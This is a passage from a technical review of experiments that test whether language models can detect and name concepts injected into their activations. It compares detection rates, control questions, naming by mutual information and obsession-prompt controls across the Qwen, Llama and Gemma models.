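The vector can still push them indirectly. Later tokens attend to the first turn and copy its altered values. Suppose an attention head computes values with a matrix W and gives a share A of its attention to the steered tokens. Leaving aside normalization and any change in the attention itself, steering adds

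α A W v

to the head's output. So a transformed copy of the concept vector reaches the answer after the researchers have removed the original. It could make "yes" more likely on any question, as apparently happened in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering had also stopped before the answer. It could equally make the model more likely to mention cats.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. The method changes the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and this steers every later token that attends to them. An altered cache therefore steers later tokens as well as preserving a record of earlier steering.

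The trace can also move to unsteered tokens. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word in a list, the attention heads that select the position attended more to the token after that word than to the word itself.

### A document, or just more text?

When the prompt accurately described the injection but gave no further information, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the first message that explains how a transformer can use the cache to access its earlier computations and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection produced the rise from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits, compared with 0.4 without it.

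The document may help the model to introspect, or make it less inclined to deny that it can. But it also makes the first turn much longer, and the researchers steer all of that turn, so later tokens have many more altered tokens to attend to. To separate these effects, vgel replaced the document with meaningless filler text of the same length. In another test, the prompt contained the document but falsely said that the concept had been injected only between the brackets. The last column below converts the pilot's percentages for "cat" into shifts in the logit difference:

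| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| Document | 0.757% | 53.1% | +5.0 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.2% | +5.4 |
| Document, false location | 3.296% | 22.3% | +2.1 |
| Document, unrelated questions | 0.001% | 0.005% | +1.6 |

vgel concludes from the percentages that length alone does not explain the improvement, but in logits, injection had at least as large an effect with filler as with the document. The document's content raised the starting point from 0.02% to 0.76%, so a similar shift brought the answer close to even odds. These results come from a single concept in a pilot. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later found that filler did little for accuracy when they described the injection correctly, but they calculate accuracy from probabilities, which can hide this kind of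 shift.

The result with the false location is harder to explain by length or noise. The steering was the same and the prompt differed by only one sentence, yet the shift fell by more than half. vgel takes this as evidence of introspection. A simpler possibility is that the model attended mainly to the brackets when the prompt pointed to them, and that those few tokens held less of the trace.

### The control questions

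Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked four kinds of unrelated question after the same steered first turn. These are the largest changes they found when the prompt described the injection correctly:

| Questions | Example | "Yes" without injection | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 always-no | "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" | about 0% | under 0.2 points |
| 8 always-yes | "Is the Earth a planet?" | about 100% | under 0.2 points |
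| 6 ambiguous | "Is a calzone a pizza?" | about 50% | 8.0 points |
| 4 confusing | "Do most spiders have six legs?" | unreliable | 25.8 points |
| Detection, with the document | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | 0.8% | 39.1 points |

The always-no result can't rule out an equal shift in logits, but the pilot's more precise figures can for "cat". If steering with "cat" had shifted the control questions by the same 5.0 logits as the detection question, their average probability of "yes" would have risen from 0.001% to about 0.15%, but it rose only to 0.005%. A general bias toward "yes" therefore can't explain the pilot's result for "cat". Neither can a simple loss of confidence, which should have shifted these more confident answers further and could not have raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question above 50%.

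The confusing questions are a more serious problem, because under several prompts the answers to them shifted by more points than the answer to the detection question. In the pilot, vgel had dropped every question to which the unsteered model had more than a 1% chance of answering "yes", including one about remembering previous conversations.

Percentage points exaggerate how sensitive the confusing questions are, though. If a confusing question starts anywhere between 10% and 50%, a rise of 25.8 points is a shift of only about 1.1 to 1.6 logits. The detection question shifted by 4.4 logits with the document, so it was probably more sensitive than the confusing questions in that condition. Without the document it shifted by only 0.4 logits, which a general effect on uncertain answers might fully explain.

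The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same length at every layer, using a new one for each concept and each of the ten versions of its vector. Over 16 prompts, the random directions raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. On one prompt they raised it by 10.9 points, so on the other 15 they must have lowered it slightly on average. That prompt included a poetic text about attention and salience. The same text raised the baseline to 47% when combined with the accurate description, so the model may already have been undecided on this prompt and easily swayed.

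As in Lindsey's experiment, this shows that the model isn't responding to the size of the disturbance alone, but it could still be responding to any disturbance along directions it uses.

### False and vague descriptions

Qwen-32B did about as well when the prompt gave a false description of the intervention as when it gave the true one. In the false version, the researchers said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights to make a concept more prominent, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. The document improved performance with both descriptions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that the model cannot identify what kind of intervention took place.

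It often did better when they specified no mechanism and asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" They compare prompts by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to trials with and without injection:

accuracy = ½ [ p(yes, with injection) + p(no, without injection) ]

This score equals 50% plus half the increase in the rate of "yes" answers that injection causes. The accurate description without a document scored 50.1%, essentially chance. The question about salience scored between 68% and 84%, with the highest score coming from filler text, which contains no information about introspection.

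The question about salience is also easier to answer truthfully. If the cached trace makes "love" more active than other concepts, the model can correctly answer "yes" without detecting that anyone put the concept there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have better access to what seems prominent than to what someone did to its activations. They also consider whether the accurate description triggers a learned denial.

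In Llama-3.3-70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from about 75% to about 38%. Since 38% is 12 points below chance, injection must have lowered the probability of "yes" by about 24 points, so the model must have given "yes" a probability of at least about 24% without injection. Injection also lowered the probability of "yes" in Qwen-32B, from a baseline of 47%, when the researchers combined the accurate description with the poetic text.

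These reversals are hard to explain with any simple account. A yes-bias would raise "yes" in both models, and a loss of confidence would not push 47% further down. If a model used the document to detect injections better, it should not become more likely to deny them. The injection evidently influences the answer, and the rest of the prompt helps determine whether it shifts toward "yes" or "no".

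### A signal that fades before the output

The logit lens shows a much stronger response inside Qwen-32B than in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese one, at each layer. Although they injected at layers 21 to 42, the signal appeared only around layer 48. It peaked around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% under injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

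Vgel, Vaněk and colleagues consider three explanations for the drop. Training as an assistant may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, the original training text may make such claims unlikely, or the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a summary of the work, they suggest that Claude's 20% success rate might likewise underestimate the signal inside the model.

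In the pilot, vgel found two separate rises in "yes". The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with strong steering and the long prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about 61, appeared in every condition, though less strongly in the run without injection. The drop at the end also appeared in every condition. The evidence for detection is therefore the gap between injected and normal runs, since a high "yes" at layer 60 is not in itself a sign of detection, and the last layers may lower "yes" on this question whether or not it is accurate.

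### Strength, layers and a borrowed cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used one strength per model: 20 for Qwen-32B, and 10 and 2.5 for the two larger models. Their results therefore don't show at what strength detection begins, or whether it rises steadily from there. The pilot provides only limited evidence on this. Lowering the strength from 20 to 5 removed the first of the two rises in the logit lens but not the second. With a vector for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that training on insecure code can cause, vgel had to lower the strength from 20 to 10 to get a larger shift towards "yes".

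The choice of layers mattered more. vgel tried every possible range to find those that made "yes" most likely under "cat", and settled on layers 18 to 33. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose from 53% to 89% for "cat". For "bread", which wasn't used in the search, it rose from 20% to 73%. Answers to the control questions didn't change. Detection increased even though the new range covers 16 layers instead of 22.

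At the same time, topic leakage seemed to disappear. When vgel left steering on at the new layers and asked the model what it was thinking about, the model no longer mentioned cats or bread and instead offered to help with the user's query. This counts against the idea that a model says "yes" to bring up the concept, since "yes" became more likely as the model became less inclined to mention the concept. However, the evidence that this inclination weakened is one printed reply per concept, and vgel was unsure how to interpret it.

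In a further test without a steering vector, vgel used a version of the model fine-tuned on insecure code to compute the cache for the first turn, then let the original model continue. With the document, the probability of "yes" on the detection question rose from 0.8% to 6.0%. On unrelated questions, it rose from 0.001% to 0.016%. These are shifts of about 2.1 and 2.8 logits, so the swap moved the controls at least as far as the detection question, and the rise on the detection question may not mean that the original model noticed the other model's activations.

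### Picking the concept from a list

A "yes" does not show which concept the researchers injected. Qwen-32B could not name the concept in an open-ended answer and tended to make generic guesses, according to vgel and colleagues. In the pilot, the probability of "cat" peaked at around 0.5% in the logit lens, even after vgel had written most of the answer for the model. Words like "inject" and "thought" gained the most probability.

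Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts plus "no injection", and asked it for a number. They repeated each trial with five different orderings so that a preference for a particular number would average out. They read the answer with the logit lens, mainly at layer 62, because most of the signal had faded by the output.

They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

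I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

x is the injected concept and y is the model's choice, excluding "no injection". If the choice is independent of the injected concept, P(x,y) equals P(x)P(y) and the result is zero. If the choice determines the concept, the result is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Across the 24 prompts, Qwen-32B scored between 0.52 and 1.66 bits. At 1.66 bits, the remaining uncertainty is about that of a choice among three equally likely concepts.

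Generic noise cannot produce this result, because a disturbance that was the same for every concept would lead to the same choices. A direct boost to the word "love" cannot produce it either, because the model must answer with a digit whose meaning changes from list to list. At least in this experiment, that rules out the suggestion in *Introspection or entropy?* that steering simply supplies the correct name.

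Mutual information does not measure accuracy, though. Suppose a model says "bread" whenever someone injects "cats", and "cats" whenever someone injects "bread". Its answers are always wrong, but they contain one full bit of information about which of the two was injected.

With the accurate description and the document, Qwen-32B scored 1.05 bits. It assigned the correct concept a probability of 98.7% when the researchers injected "programming", but only 25.3% for "love", 10.8% for "music" and less than 5% for each of the other six. It is a coding model, and it chose "programming" a third of the time on average, whatever they injected. With a poetic description and document, it also identified "death" and "truth" in more than 70% of cases. It never identified "cats" or "bread" correctly.

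The two failures involve the concepts that vgel used to demonstrate detection. Injecting "cat" could make "yes" the more likely answer, but with a similar prompt the model gave "cats" a probability of only 0.02% when it had to choose from a list. vgel and colleagues say they chose the nine concepts partly for how well the model detected them. The detection rates may therefore be higher than for an average concept, and the naming scores may be lower than a better list would give.

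Detection and naming tend to improve together. Across 16 prompts for Qwen-32B, sensitivity to injection and mutual information had a correlation of 0.68, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first interpreted as a sign of one underlying capacity. But a prompt that lets more of the cached trace reach the answer would improve both even if they used different mechanisms. And among the first nine prompts the researchers tried on Llama-3.3-70B, the one that combined the accurate description with the document was the best for naming but pushed detection below chance.

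### Persistence and recognition

Lederman and Mahowald, who ran their own experiment in which steering stops before the reply, accept that the cache keeps information about the concept. But they object that effects of steering "may persist without being meta-cognitively recognized". In their view, the list test doesn't distinguish a concept that steering has made more likely from one that the model has recognized as injected.

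A model that has just read a page about bread would probably pick "bread" from such a list too. Attention could match the active concept to the item on the list and copy its number. In the injection experiment, nothing in the text mentions the concept, so an outside reader could not identify it, but the model might use the same matching process. To do so, it would not need to represent the concept as a thought or as something out of place.

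In a revised version of their paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues largely agree. They now claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer. They write that none of their results requires a process that monitors the model's own states as such. They still call this introspection, in the narrow sense of a report that depends causally on an internal state and that others could not make from the transcript. They also allow that the "yes" could come from a signal that something is unusual, without any indication of what, while the choice from the list comes from the persisting concept.

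## Detecting an injection without knowing its content

If a trace of "bread" can lead a model to name the word correctly without recognizing the injection, then the model's claim to detect an injection and its correct answer may have different causes. A score that requires both, like Lindsey's, can't show whether they do. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. They later changed their minds about one of the main findings and retitled the paper *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

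### More claims than correct names

They repeated Lindsey's test with his 50 words and 771 other common nouns. They injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths in Qwen, and at eight layers and four strengths in Llama, for a total of almost 88,000 trials. Steering continued throughout the reply, as in the original test. Claude 3 Haiku graded the replies. They left out incoherent replies, which may have biased the rates.

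The detection rate reached 53.9% at Qwen's best layer and 31.7% at Llama's. Without steering, neither model ever claimed an injection. The Llama figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded steering strengths at which detection stayed below 25% even at the best layer.

The models named the injected concept correctly much less often. Qwen did so in 10.5% of trials with injection at layer 65, and Llama in 4.5% of trials with injection at layer 50. Even these rates are generous, because the grader was instructed to accept any answer close in meaning, such as "cold" for "snow".

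The models may also detect more injections than they report. When they denied an injection, the logit lens showed the ratio of "yes" to "no" rising to at least ten times its normal level in the middle layers, then falling again near the output. Steering had no comparable effect on unrelated factual questions.

### Hands, cows and other models

Lindsey's control questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs, come without any build-up, whereas the detection question follows a researcher's description of something strange that will happen on half of the trials. Steering might make a model more willing to go along with such a story. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the build-up and changed the question.

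In one version, Qwen was told that half of the trials would involve the experience of having hands. With steering at layer 30 and strength 6, it answered that it had hands in 29% of trials. In another version, the prompt contained the usual explanation of thought injection, followed by the question, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always answered no without steering. Steering at layer 30 made it answer yes in up to 16.3% of trials, and steering at later layers did so less often.

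At these layers and strengths, Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts in roughly 30–60% of trials. The researchers take the gap as a sign that the model has some genuine access to its state. However, as with Lindsey's control questions, the gap could also arise because the questions start at different logits. Suppose the injection shifts every question's logits by the same amount and brings the detection question to 50%. The hands question would then reach 29% if it had started 0.9 logits lower, and the cow question would reach 16.3% if it had started 1.6 logits lower. Claims this far-fetched could easily start that much lower.

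In the most troublesome control, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher explains thought injection to another AI model, which replies only "Ok." The first model then has to say whether the researcher injected a thought into the other one. The transcript contains no evidence either way. Unsteered models always answered no, but steered models often answered yes.

The first version of the paper explained this as an inference from surprise. Steering a model towards bread makes text about bread more probable to it and a bare "Ok." less probable, and the model treats the unlikely reply as a sign of tampering. The paper compares this to a drunk person who infers from the spinning room that he is drunk. The model could make the same inference equally well from another model's transcript, so any better detection in its own case would need another explanation.

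How much extra there was depended on the layer:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where "yes" about itself most exceeded "yes" about the other model | 25–35 (by up to 51 points) | 40–50 (by up to 15 points) |
| Layer where "yes" about the other model was most common | 70 | 30 |
| Layer where correct names were most common | 70 | 30 |

At the strongest settings in Qwen's later layers, its claims about the other model outnumbered its claims about itself. The last two rows of the table matter for any experiment that chooses its layer by counting replies that both claim detection and name the concept. In these two models, that method would favor the layers where the model is also most likely to say that someone tampered with another model. Lindsey used such a measure to choose the layer for Opus 4.1.

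A general readiness to agree doesn't explain the results at later layers very well, since answers about the cow moved the other way there. The inference from surprise fits better, because an odd transcript is some evidence that someone has tampered with the other model but no evidence about cows.

### Why they revised their reading

In the first version, Lederman and Mahowald took the large gap at Qwen's early layers as evidence that the model has "direct access" to its internal states. But the prompt about the other model was also much longer than the original, because it quoted the whole conversation. To check whether the length mattered, they wrote long prompts that quoted the same conversation but described it as one between a researcher and "yourself".

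Detection at early layers was now about as low as in the other model. It stayed low even when the researchers asked Qwen whether it was currently detecting an injected thought, based on its "current internals". They concluded that prompt length had caused the gap.

That last variant may be stronger evidence against introspection than the length problem alone. The vector was still active while Qwen answered, and the question was about its own present state. If the model had a signal of abnormality that it could consult when asked, it should have been able to answer. Its early-layer reports seem to depend on being asked in a particular way.

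They also tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model. It addressed "you, Qwen" and "you, Chat", gave Chat its own turn in the conversation, and asked Qwen to detect thoughts injected into Chat. Claims about the other model rose far above their level with the long prompt, though they often remained significantly below Qwen's claims about itself. The researchers think the remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident now because the results are sensitive to wording and Chat's role is unfamiliar.

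### Apples

When Qwen claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). The next most common wrong answer, "dog", accounted for 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The word makes up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles, so its frequency in the language does not explain why the models named it so often.

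When the models named the wrong concept, their answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and Llama's were also more common words. In Qwen, the differences in concreteness and pleasantness remained even without the answer "apple". This is evidence against partial access to the content, which should make wrong answers at least resemble the injected concepts.

For Qwen, "apple" looks like a stock answer. It gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% when asked to name a word, yet still tends to answer "apple" when it guesses the content of an injection incorrectly. Lederman and Mahowald do not settle on a cause.

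They looked for a tendency to say "apple" in the unsteered injection prompt and found a probability of at most 0.014% at any layer. This is weak evidence against such a tendency, because the next word at that point should be something like "yes" or "no". A better check would be to let the unsteered model finish a prefilled claim of detection, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered "elephant".

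Steering may itself contribute to "yes" answers. When asked an unrelated control question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", Qwen said no without steering but yes in 22.7% of steered trials, although the injected concepts were words like "editor", "statement" and "sample".

Qwen's wrong guesses of "apple" were most frequent at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, where they often made up more than 85% of the wrong names. These are also the early layers where Qwen's claims of an injection in itself most outnumbered its claims of one in the other model. So the detections that are hardest to explain as inferences from the transcript gave the least information about what was injected.

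### What changes the name but not the detection

Three further experiments affected detection and naming differently. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected concept, so that the model seemed to have answered the explanation of the experiment with, for example, "Blood." This raised correct naming from 10.5% to 30.9% at layer 65 in Qwen and from 4.5% to 17.1% at layer 50 in Llama. The largest gain in detection at each injection strength was between 11 and 17 points in Qwen and between 8 and 13 points in Llama.

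The researchers conclude that priming helps naming more than detection. In Llama, the largest gains are about equal in percentage points, and the difference is clear only relative to naming's low starting rate. Priming also puts the answer in the model's text, so naming would be expected to improve. The result does show that a model can get the name from its text while the detection comes from another source.

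In the second experiment, the researchers steered Qwen at strength 6 but stopped at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but correctly named what was injected much less often, especially when the steering was at middle and late layers. Detection therefore doesn't need steering during the reply, but correct naming largely does. Steering could still have pushed the model directly towards "yes", because the model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, which was still steered.

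The third experiment measured how far into the reply the name appeared. With injection at layers 20 to 35, wrong names came after about 12 words on average, roughly the length of "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The injected thought is about apple." Correct names came later, after about 15 words for layer 20 and 43 for layer 35.

Qwen was also inconsistent at naming the concept correctly. The timing experiment tested 821 concepts at four layers and two strengths, with several trials for each of the 6,568 combinations. Qwen gave the right name in every trial for only nine combinations. If the model could read the concept from its own state, one would expect it to name the concept about as reliably as it reports an injection.

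### How leakage can supply the name

Topic leakage can explain these results if detection leaves the model with a blank to fill. Suppose the reply has reached "The injected thought is about", and without steering "apple" would lead "bread" by g logits at this point. Steering with the bread vector adds s logits to "bread" relative to "apple". Then

p(bread) / p(apple) = e^(s − g)

If g is 6, "apple" is about seven times as likely as "bread" when s is 4, and "bread" is about seven times as likely as "apple" when s is 8. The model's answer changes from wrong to right even though its detection of the injection has not changed.

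When the researchers stop steering before the reply, s shrinks and the model answers "apple" more often. A vector injected at a late layer has fewer layers left to transform it before the output. This would make s larger, which fits the peak in correct names at Qwen's layer 70. In a long reply, steering acts on every word, and any drift towards bread makes the next mention of bread more likely, so correct names should tend to appear late in the reply.

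Detection rates still differ between concepts. In a Gemma model, where detection and naming appear to use largely separate circuits, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a linear formula applied to the concept vectors accounted for 44.4% of the variance in detection rates. The injected concept therefore affects whether the model says "yes". But the "yes" can still carry almost no information about which concept it was, just as a smoke alarm is more sensitive to some fires than others but sounds the same for all of them.

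Other models are better at naming the injected concept. Qwen-32B could pick some injected concepts from a list. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B was given a blank gray image and reported 44.7% of injected concepts. It gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials, so about 70% of its reports named the right concept. Under the same steering, when the prompt asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept in 3.3% of trials. This roughly tenfold difference appears too large for leakage to explain.

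But g, the lead that steering has to overcome, depends on the prompt, as the same experiment shows. The introspection prompt also asked the model what it saw, and in 22.7% of trials the model answered by naming the injected concept as an object in the blank image. When the researchers removed a sentence saying that injected thoughts are separate from the image, this rose to 65%, and replies that correctly named the concept only as a thought fell from 34.7% to 10.0%. So steering can fill one blank with the concept far more often than another, and 3.3% is not an upper limit on leakage. Gemma's result still poorly fits a model that detects something and then falls back on a stock answer, and testing that result with several differently worded blanks would be worthwhile.

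### A signal and a guess

The first version of the paper describes detection as a real internal signal that something is unusual, and says the model then guesses what it was. It bases this account on a psychology paper, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people who explain their own judgments often don't observe the causes. They apply a theory of what would plausibly have caused such a judgment, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

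In one of their experiments, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. In several other studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same effects that the participants wrongly reported. If outsiders give the same account, we don't need to assume that the participants had any private information.

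The parallel works well for the guess. "Apple" is a plausible thing for an experimenter to inject, and a model could produce it without introspecting. The question about the other model also follows the same logic as using outside observers, except that this observer is steered too. The parallel is weaker for the signal, because Nisbett and Wilson stressed that people often cannot report even that a mental process took place, whereas the claim about Qwen and Llama is that they notice an abnormality and are wrong only about its content.

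### A signal or only a disturbance

Singh and colleagues question what detection consists of. They note that this is separate from the content-agnostic argument, which concerns whether detection includes knowing the content. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its internal states to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare introspection to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as compute with them. A model using the threshold rule they imagine would report injections without any such description.

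Some versions of this view conflict with the experiments. Random directions already counted against a detector that responds only to size, and in *Did I See It or Think It?* Gemma-3-27B reported none of 150 random directions injected at the same relative strength as the concepts. If steering always pushed a model towards "yes", it would also do so when the model is asked whether someone injected a thought into another model, whose reply in the transcript is "Blood." instead of "Ok." Without steering, Qwen answered "yes" to this in 58% of cases, which is a reasonable inference from a stray word. Steering lowered this to as little as 34%. A loss of confidence doesn't explain the drop either, because it would move the rate closer to 50%. Presumably, steering a model towards blood makes the word seem less out of place.

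Singh and colleagues favor the version in which models respond to irregularity of any kind, which is harder to test. One result from the same priming experiment counts against it. Neither Qwen nor Llama ever claimed an injection without steering when the stray "Blood." appeared as the model's own reply, although both often did when another model had said it. The models could recognize the word as a sign of injection, but it did not lead them to report one in themselves. One odd word is a mild irregularity, though, and Singh and colleagues tried a much stronger one.

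## Odd prompts compared with altered activations

Singh and colleagues told models at length that they were obsessed with a single subject, then asked them whether anyone had injected a thought. The researchers did not alter the activations in these trials, so a model that reports an injection must be responding to something other than steering. The same thing may explain its answers when it is steered.

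### A third kind of trial

In the standard test, every unusual state is also an altered one, and more trials of the same two kinds would not help. Researchers need trials in which the state is unusual although nobody has touched it:

| Trial | Activations altered | State unusual | Text unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | no | no |
| Steered | yes | yes | no |
| Obsession prompt | no | yes | yes |

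Singh and colleagues call the new kind of trial the "gaslight" condition. They wrote 18 statements with a gap for the concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about", "The key to happiness is" and "Nothing matters except". They filled the gap with one of 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich and vagueness.

Singh and colleagues then asked the models to classify each trial in one of two formats. In the two-way format, they explained thought injection, told the model that it occurs on half of the trials, and asked it to begin its answer with one number for an injection and another for no injection. This format has no option for an obsession prompt, so the correct answer to one is "no injection". In the three-way format, they told the model that a third of the trials have an injection, a third have a manipulated prompt, and the rest have neither, and they assigned a number to each. The models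 were sensitive to the order of the options, so the researchers randomized it.

Having the model answer with numbers also removes one artifact, because a vector that makes the word "yes" more likely does not directly favor either number. A vector that favors "2" gives the right answer only when "2" stands for an injection. A general loss of confidence could still produce some correct detections, since it would weaken a firm "no injection" answer whichever number stood for it.

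### Steering the question but not the answer

To make a vector for sushi, Singh and colleagues asked the model to tell them something about sushi and recorded its activations on the word itself. They then subtracted the average for all the nouns and scaled the result to length 1. Lindsey recorded his vectors on the last token before the reply, so Singh and colleagues' vectors may carry less of the model's readiness to start talking about the subject. Gemma-3-27B's activations have very large norms, so they skipped the scaling for that model, and its α is not comparable with the other models' α.

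The researchers added the vector only to the tokens of "Trial 1: What do you detect?", which end the prompt. Lindsey also steered the reply, but doing so made the output of most of these models unintelligible. Leaving the reply unsteered loses little, because the answer is the reply's first token, which the model computes at the last token of the prompt, where the vector is still applied. This means the vector can still directly influence the answer. Gemma was the only model whose replies the researchers also steered, because steering its prompt alone had no effect on how it answered neutral prompts.

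They chose the layer and strength at which each model was most often correct. For Llama-3.1-70B they tried ten layers and five strengths, with 500 samples per combination, or about 16 per concept. They then reran the best combinations with 250 samples per concept, which reduces the risk of choosing one that did well by chance. For the obsession prompts, they used 500 samples per concept.

| Model | Layer, α (two-way) | Two-way result | Layer, α (three-way) | Three-way result |
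|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2, 2 | Detects injections with few false positives, but also calls obsession prompts injections | 2, 2 | Near chance, with a preference for "injection" |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8, 2.5 | Detects injections with few false positives | 2, 2 | Strong preference for "no intervention" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 4 | Detects some injections with few false positives | 4, 4 | Guesses on both kinds of intervention |
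| Qwen2.5-72B | 2, 1 | Almost never reports an injection | 2, 8 | Reports either kind of intervention in at most 7.7% of cases |

### What the models answered

Llama-3.1-70B provides the main evidence. In the two-way test, it rarely reported an injection on normal trials and often reported one on steered trials, much as Claude had in Lindsey's experiments. Singh and colleagues remark that, if this counts as introspection, Llama is substantially more introspective than the models Lindsey tested. The comparison favors Llama, because its score depends only on the number it chose, whereas Opus 4.1's 20% also required identifying the right concept. Llama also reported injections when only the prompt was unusual, so its reports did not require steering.

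With three options, Llama could not distinguish the two causes. The best layer and strength were the same as before, so the change in its answers came from the new question rather than a different injection. Gemma is harder to compare across formats because its best setting moved from layer 8 to layer 2.

Besides confusing obsession prompts with injections, Llama seems to have become worse at recognizing normal trials when a third option was added. If it had labeled every normal trial correctly and called everything else an injection, it would have been right on all normal and steered trials and wrong on all obsession prompts, for an accuracy of 67%. Its accuracy was instead close to the 33% expected by chance, and it favored the answer "injection". This suggests that it also labeled many normal trials as injections, which it had rarely done with two options.

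Gemma's preference for "no intervention" is similarly ambiguous. When a model gives the same answer to nearly everything, its answers don't show which causes it confuses. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may simply favor one option.

The prompt's wording also affected the results. Singh and colleagues wrote each prompt in two versions, one as a plain instruction and one as a conversation in which the model has already replied "Ok." Both Llama models reproduced Lindsey's pattern with either version of the two-way prompt, Gemma only with the conversation, and Qwen with neither. In the three-way test, the conversational version led Llama-3.1-70B to divide steered trials about equally between "injection" and "prompt manipulation" instead. A model that notices something odd without knowing the cause should divide its answers in roughly this way, so this result fits generic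 anomaly detection better than the plain-instruction result does.

Detection also varied widely between concepts, so an average over all 32 describes few of them well. But the overall failure is fairly robust, since every combination of model and wording that reproduced Lindsey's result in the two-way test was unreliable in the three-way test, even at the layer and strength that worked best for that model.

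Injecting at layer 2 doesn't seem to explain Llama's result, because the search extended to layer 79 and Llama did no better with any of the later layers that the researchers tried. A later layer might have been expected to help. Layer 2 is near the bottom of an 80-layer network, so almost the whole network processes the altered state, much as it would process an altered word. An injection there should therefore be harder to distinguish from a change in the text than one made two-thirds of the way up, where Opus 4.1 did best.

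### Trying out the threshold rule

Singh and colleagues' imaginary rule, which prints "my activations were altered" whenever the state vector is long enough, would do very well in the standard test. Take Llama-3.1-8B at its best two-way setting, a vector of length 4 added at layer 2. Rubin and colleagues put the typical activation there at about 2.5. If the added vector is at right angles to the original state, the new length is

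√(2.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.7

which is nearly double. A threshold of 3.5 would separate most steered trials from normal ones. The rule's report would be accurate, it would depend causally on the state, and it would not pass through any text the model had written. It would thus meet three of Lindsey's four criteria, leaving only the metacognitive one to exclude it.

A model using the same rule should answer "normal" to an obsession prompt, because nothing is added to the activations in that condition and there is no reason to expect a prompt about sushi to nearly double their length. Llama-3.1-70B labeled such prompts as injections, so it was not using this rule, or at least not only this rule.

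The threshold rule is only a thought experiment. To explain what Llama does, Singh and colleagues propose a general sensitivity to irregularity, like one a model might use to judge whether a sentence is acceptable. This sensitivity would respond to both strange prompts and strange activations. The obsession prompts are the condition in which it and the threshold rule would give different results.

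### Knowing a state without knowing its cause

An obsession prompt also changes a model's activations, because a model that has just read that it cannot stop thinking about sushi will represent sushi strongly. Researchers make concept vectors by recording a model's activations as it reads the concept's name, so the steered model and the prompted model may both represent sushi unusually strongly. If Llama reports an injection in both cases, it may be describing its state correctly and be wrong only about the cause in the prompted case.

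Introspection doesn't normally require knowing what caused a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), it is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, though no simple definition is widely accepted. Someone can notice that she is anxious without knowing whether the coffee or the news caused it. Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about what had lowered their ratings of a film, but nobody would conclude that they didn't know how much they had enjoyed it.

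The wording of the two-way prompt makes Llama's mistake even more forgivable. The researcher tells the model that they may inject a thought "into your mind", then asks for the concept "you believe I made you think about". A researcher who writes that the answer to everything is sushi has, in a plain sense, made the model think about sushi. Since the prompt has no option for prompt manipulation, "injection" is arguably the closer of the two answers.

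This defense supports a weaker claim than the one under test. In the standard experiment, the researcher describes a procedure that alters patterns of neural activity and scores the model on whether it reports that procedure correctly. If the model would give the same report after reading a strange paragraph, its accuracy is evidence that it registers something unusual, or perhaps a particular concept such as sushi, but not that it recognizes an intervention on its activations.

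The obsession prompts cannot separate the two remaining possibilities, that the model detects irregularity or that it reports whatever concept is unusually active, because they are bizarre and also make one concept prominent. Two more kinds of prompt would help. An ordinary sushi recipe should make the concept active without being very irregular, while a garbled paragraph on no particular subject should be irregular without making any concept prominent. A model that detects irregularity should report an injection after the garbled text but not after the recipe, and a model that reports unusually active concepts should do the reverse. The commenter's test, in which Qwen mistook misspelled sentences for injected ones, favors irregularity. Lederman and Mahowald's content-agnostic account is also closer to that explanation.

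### What success would show

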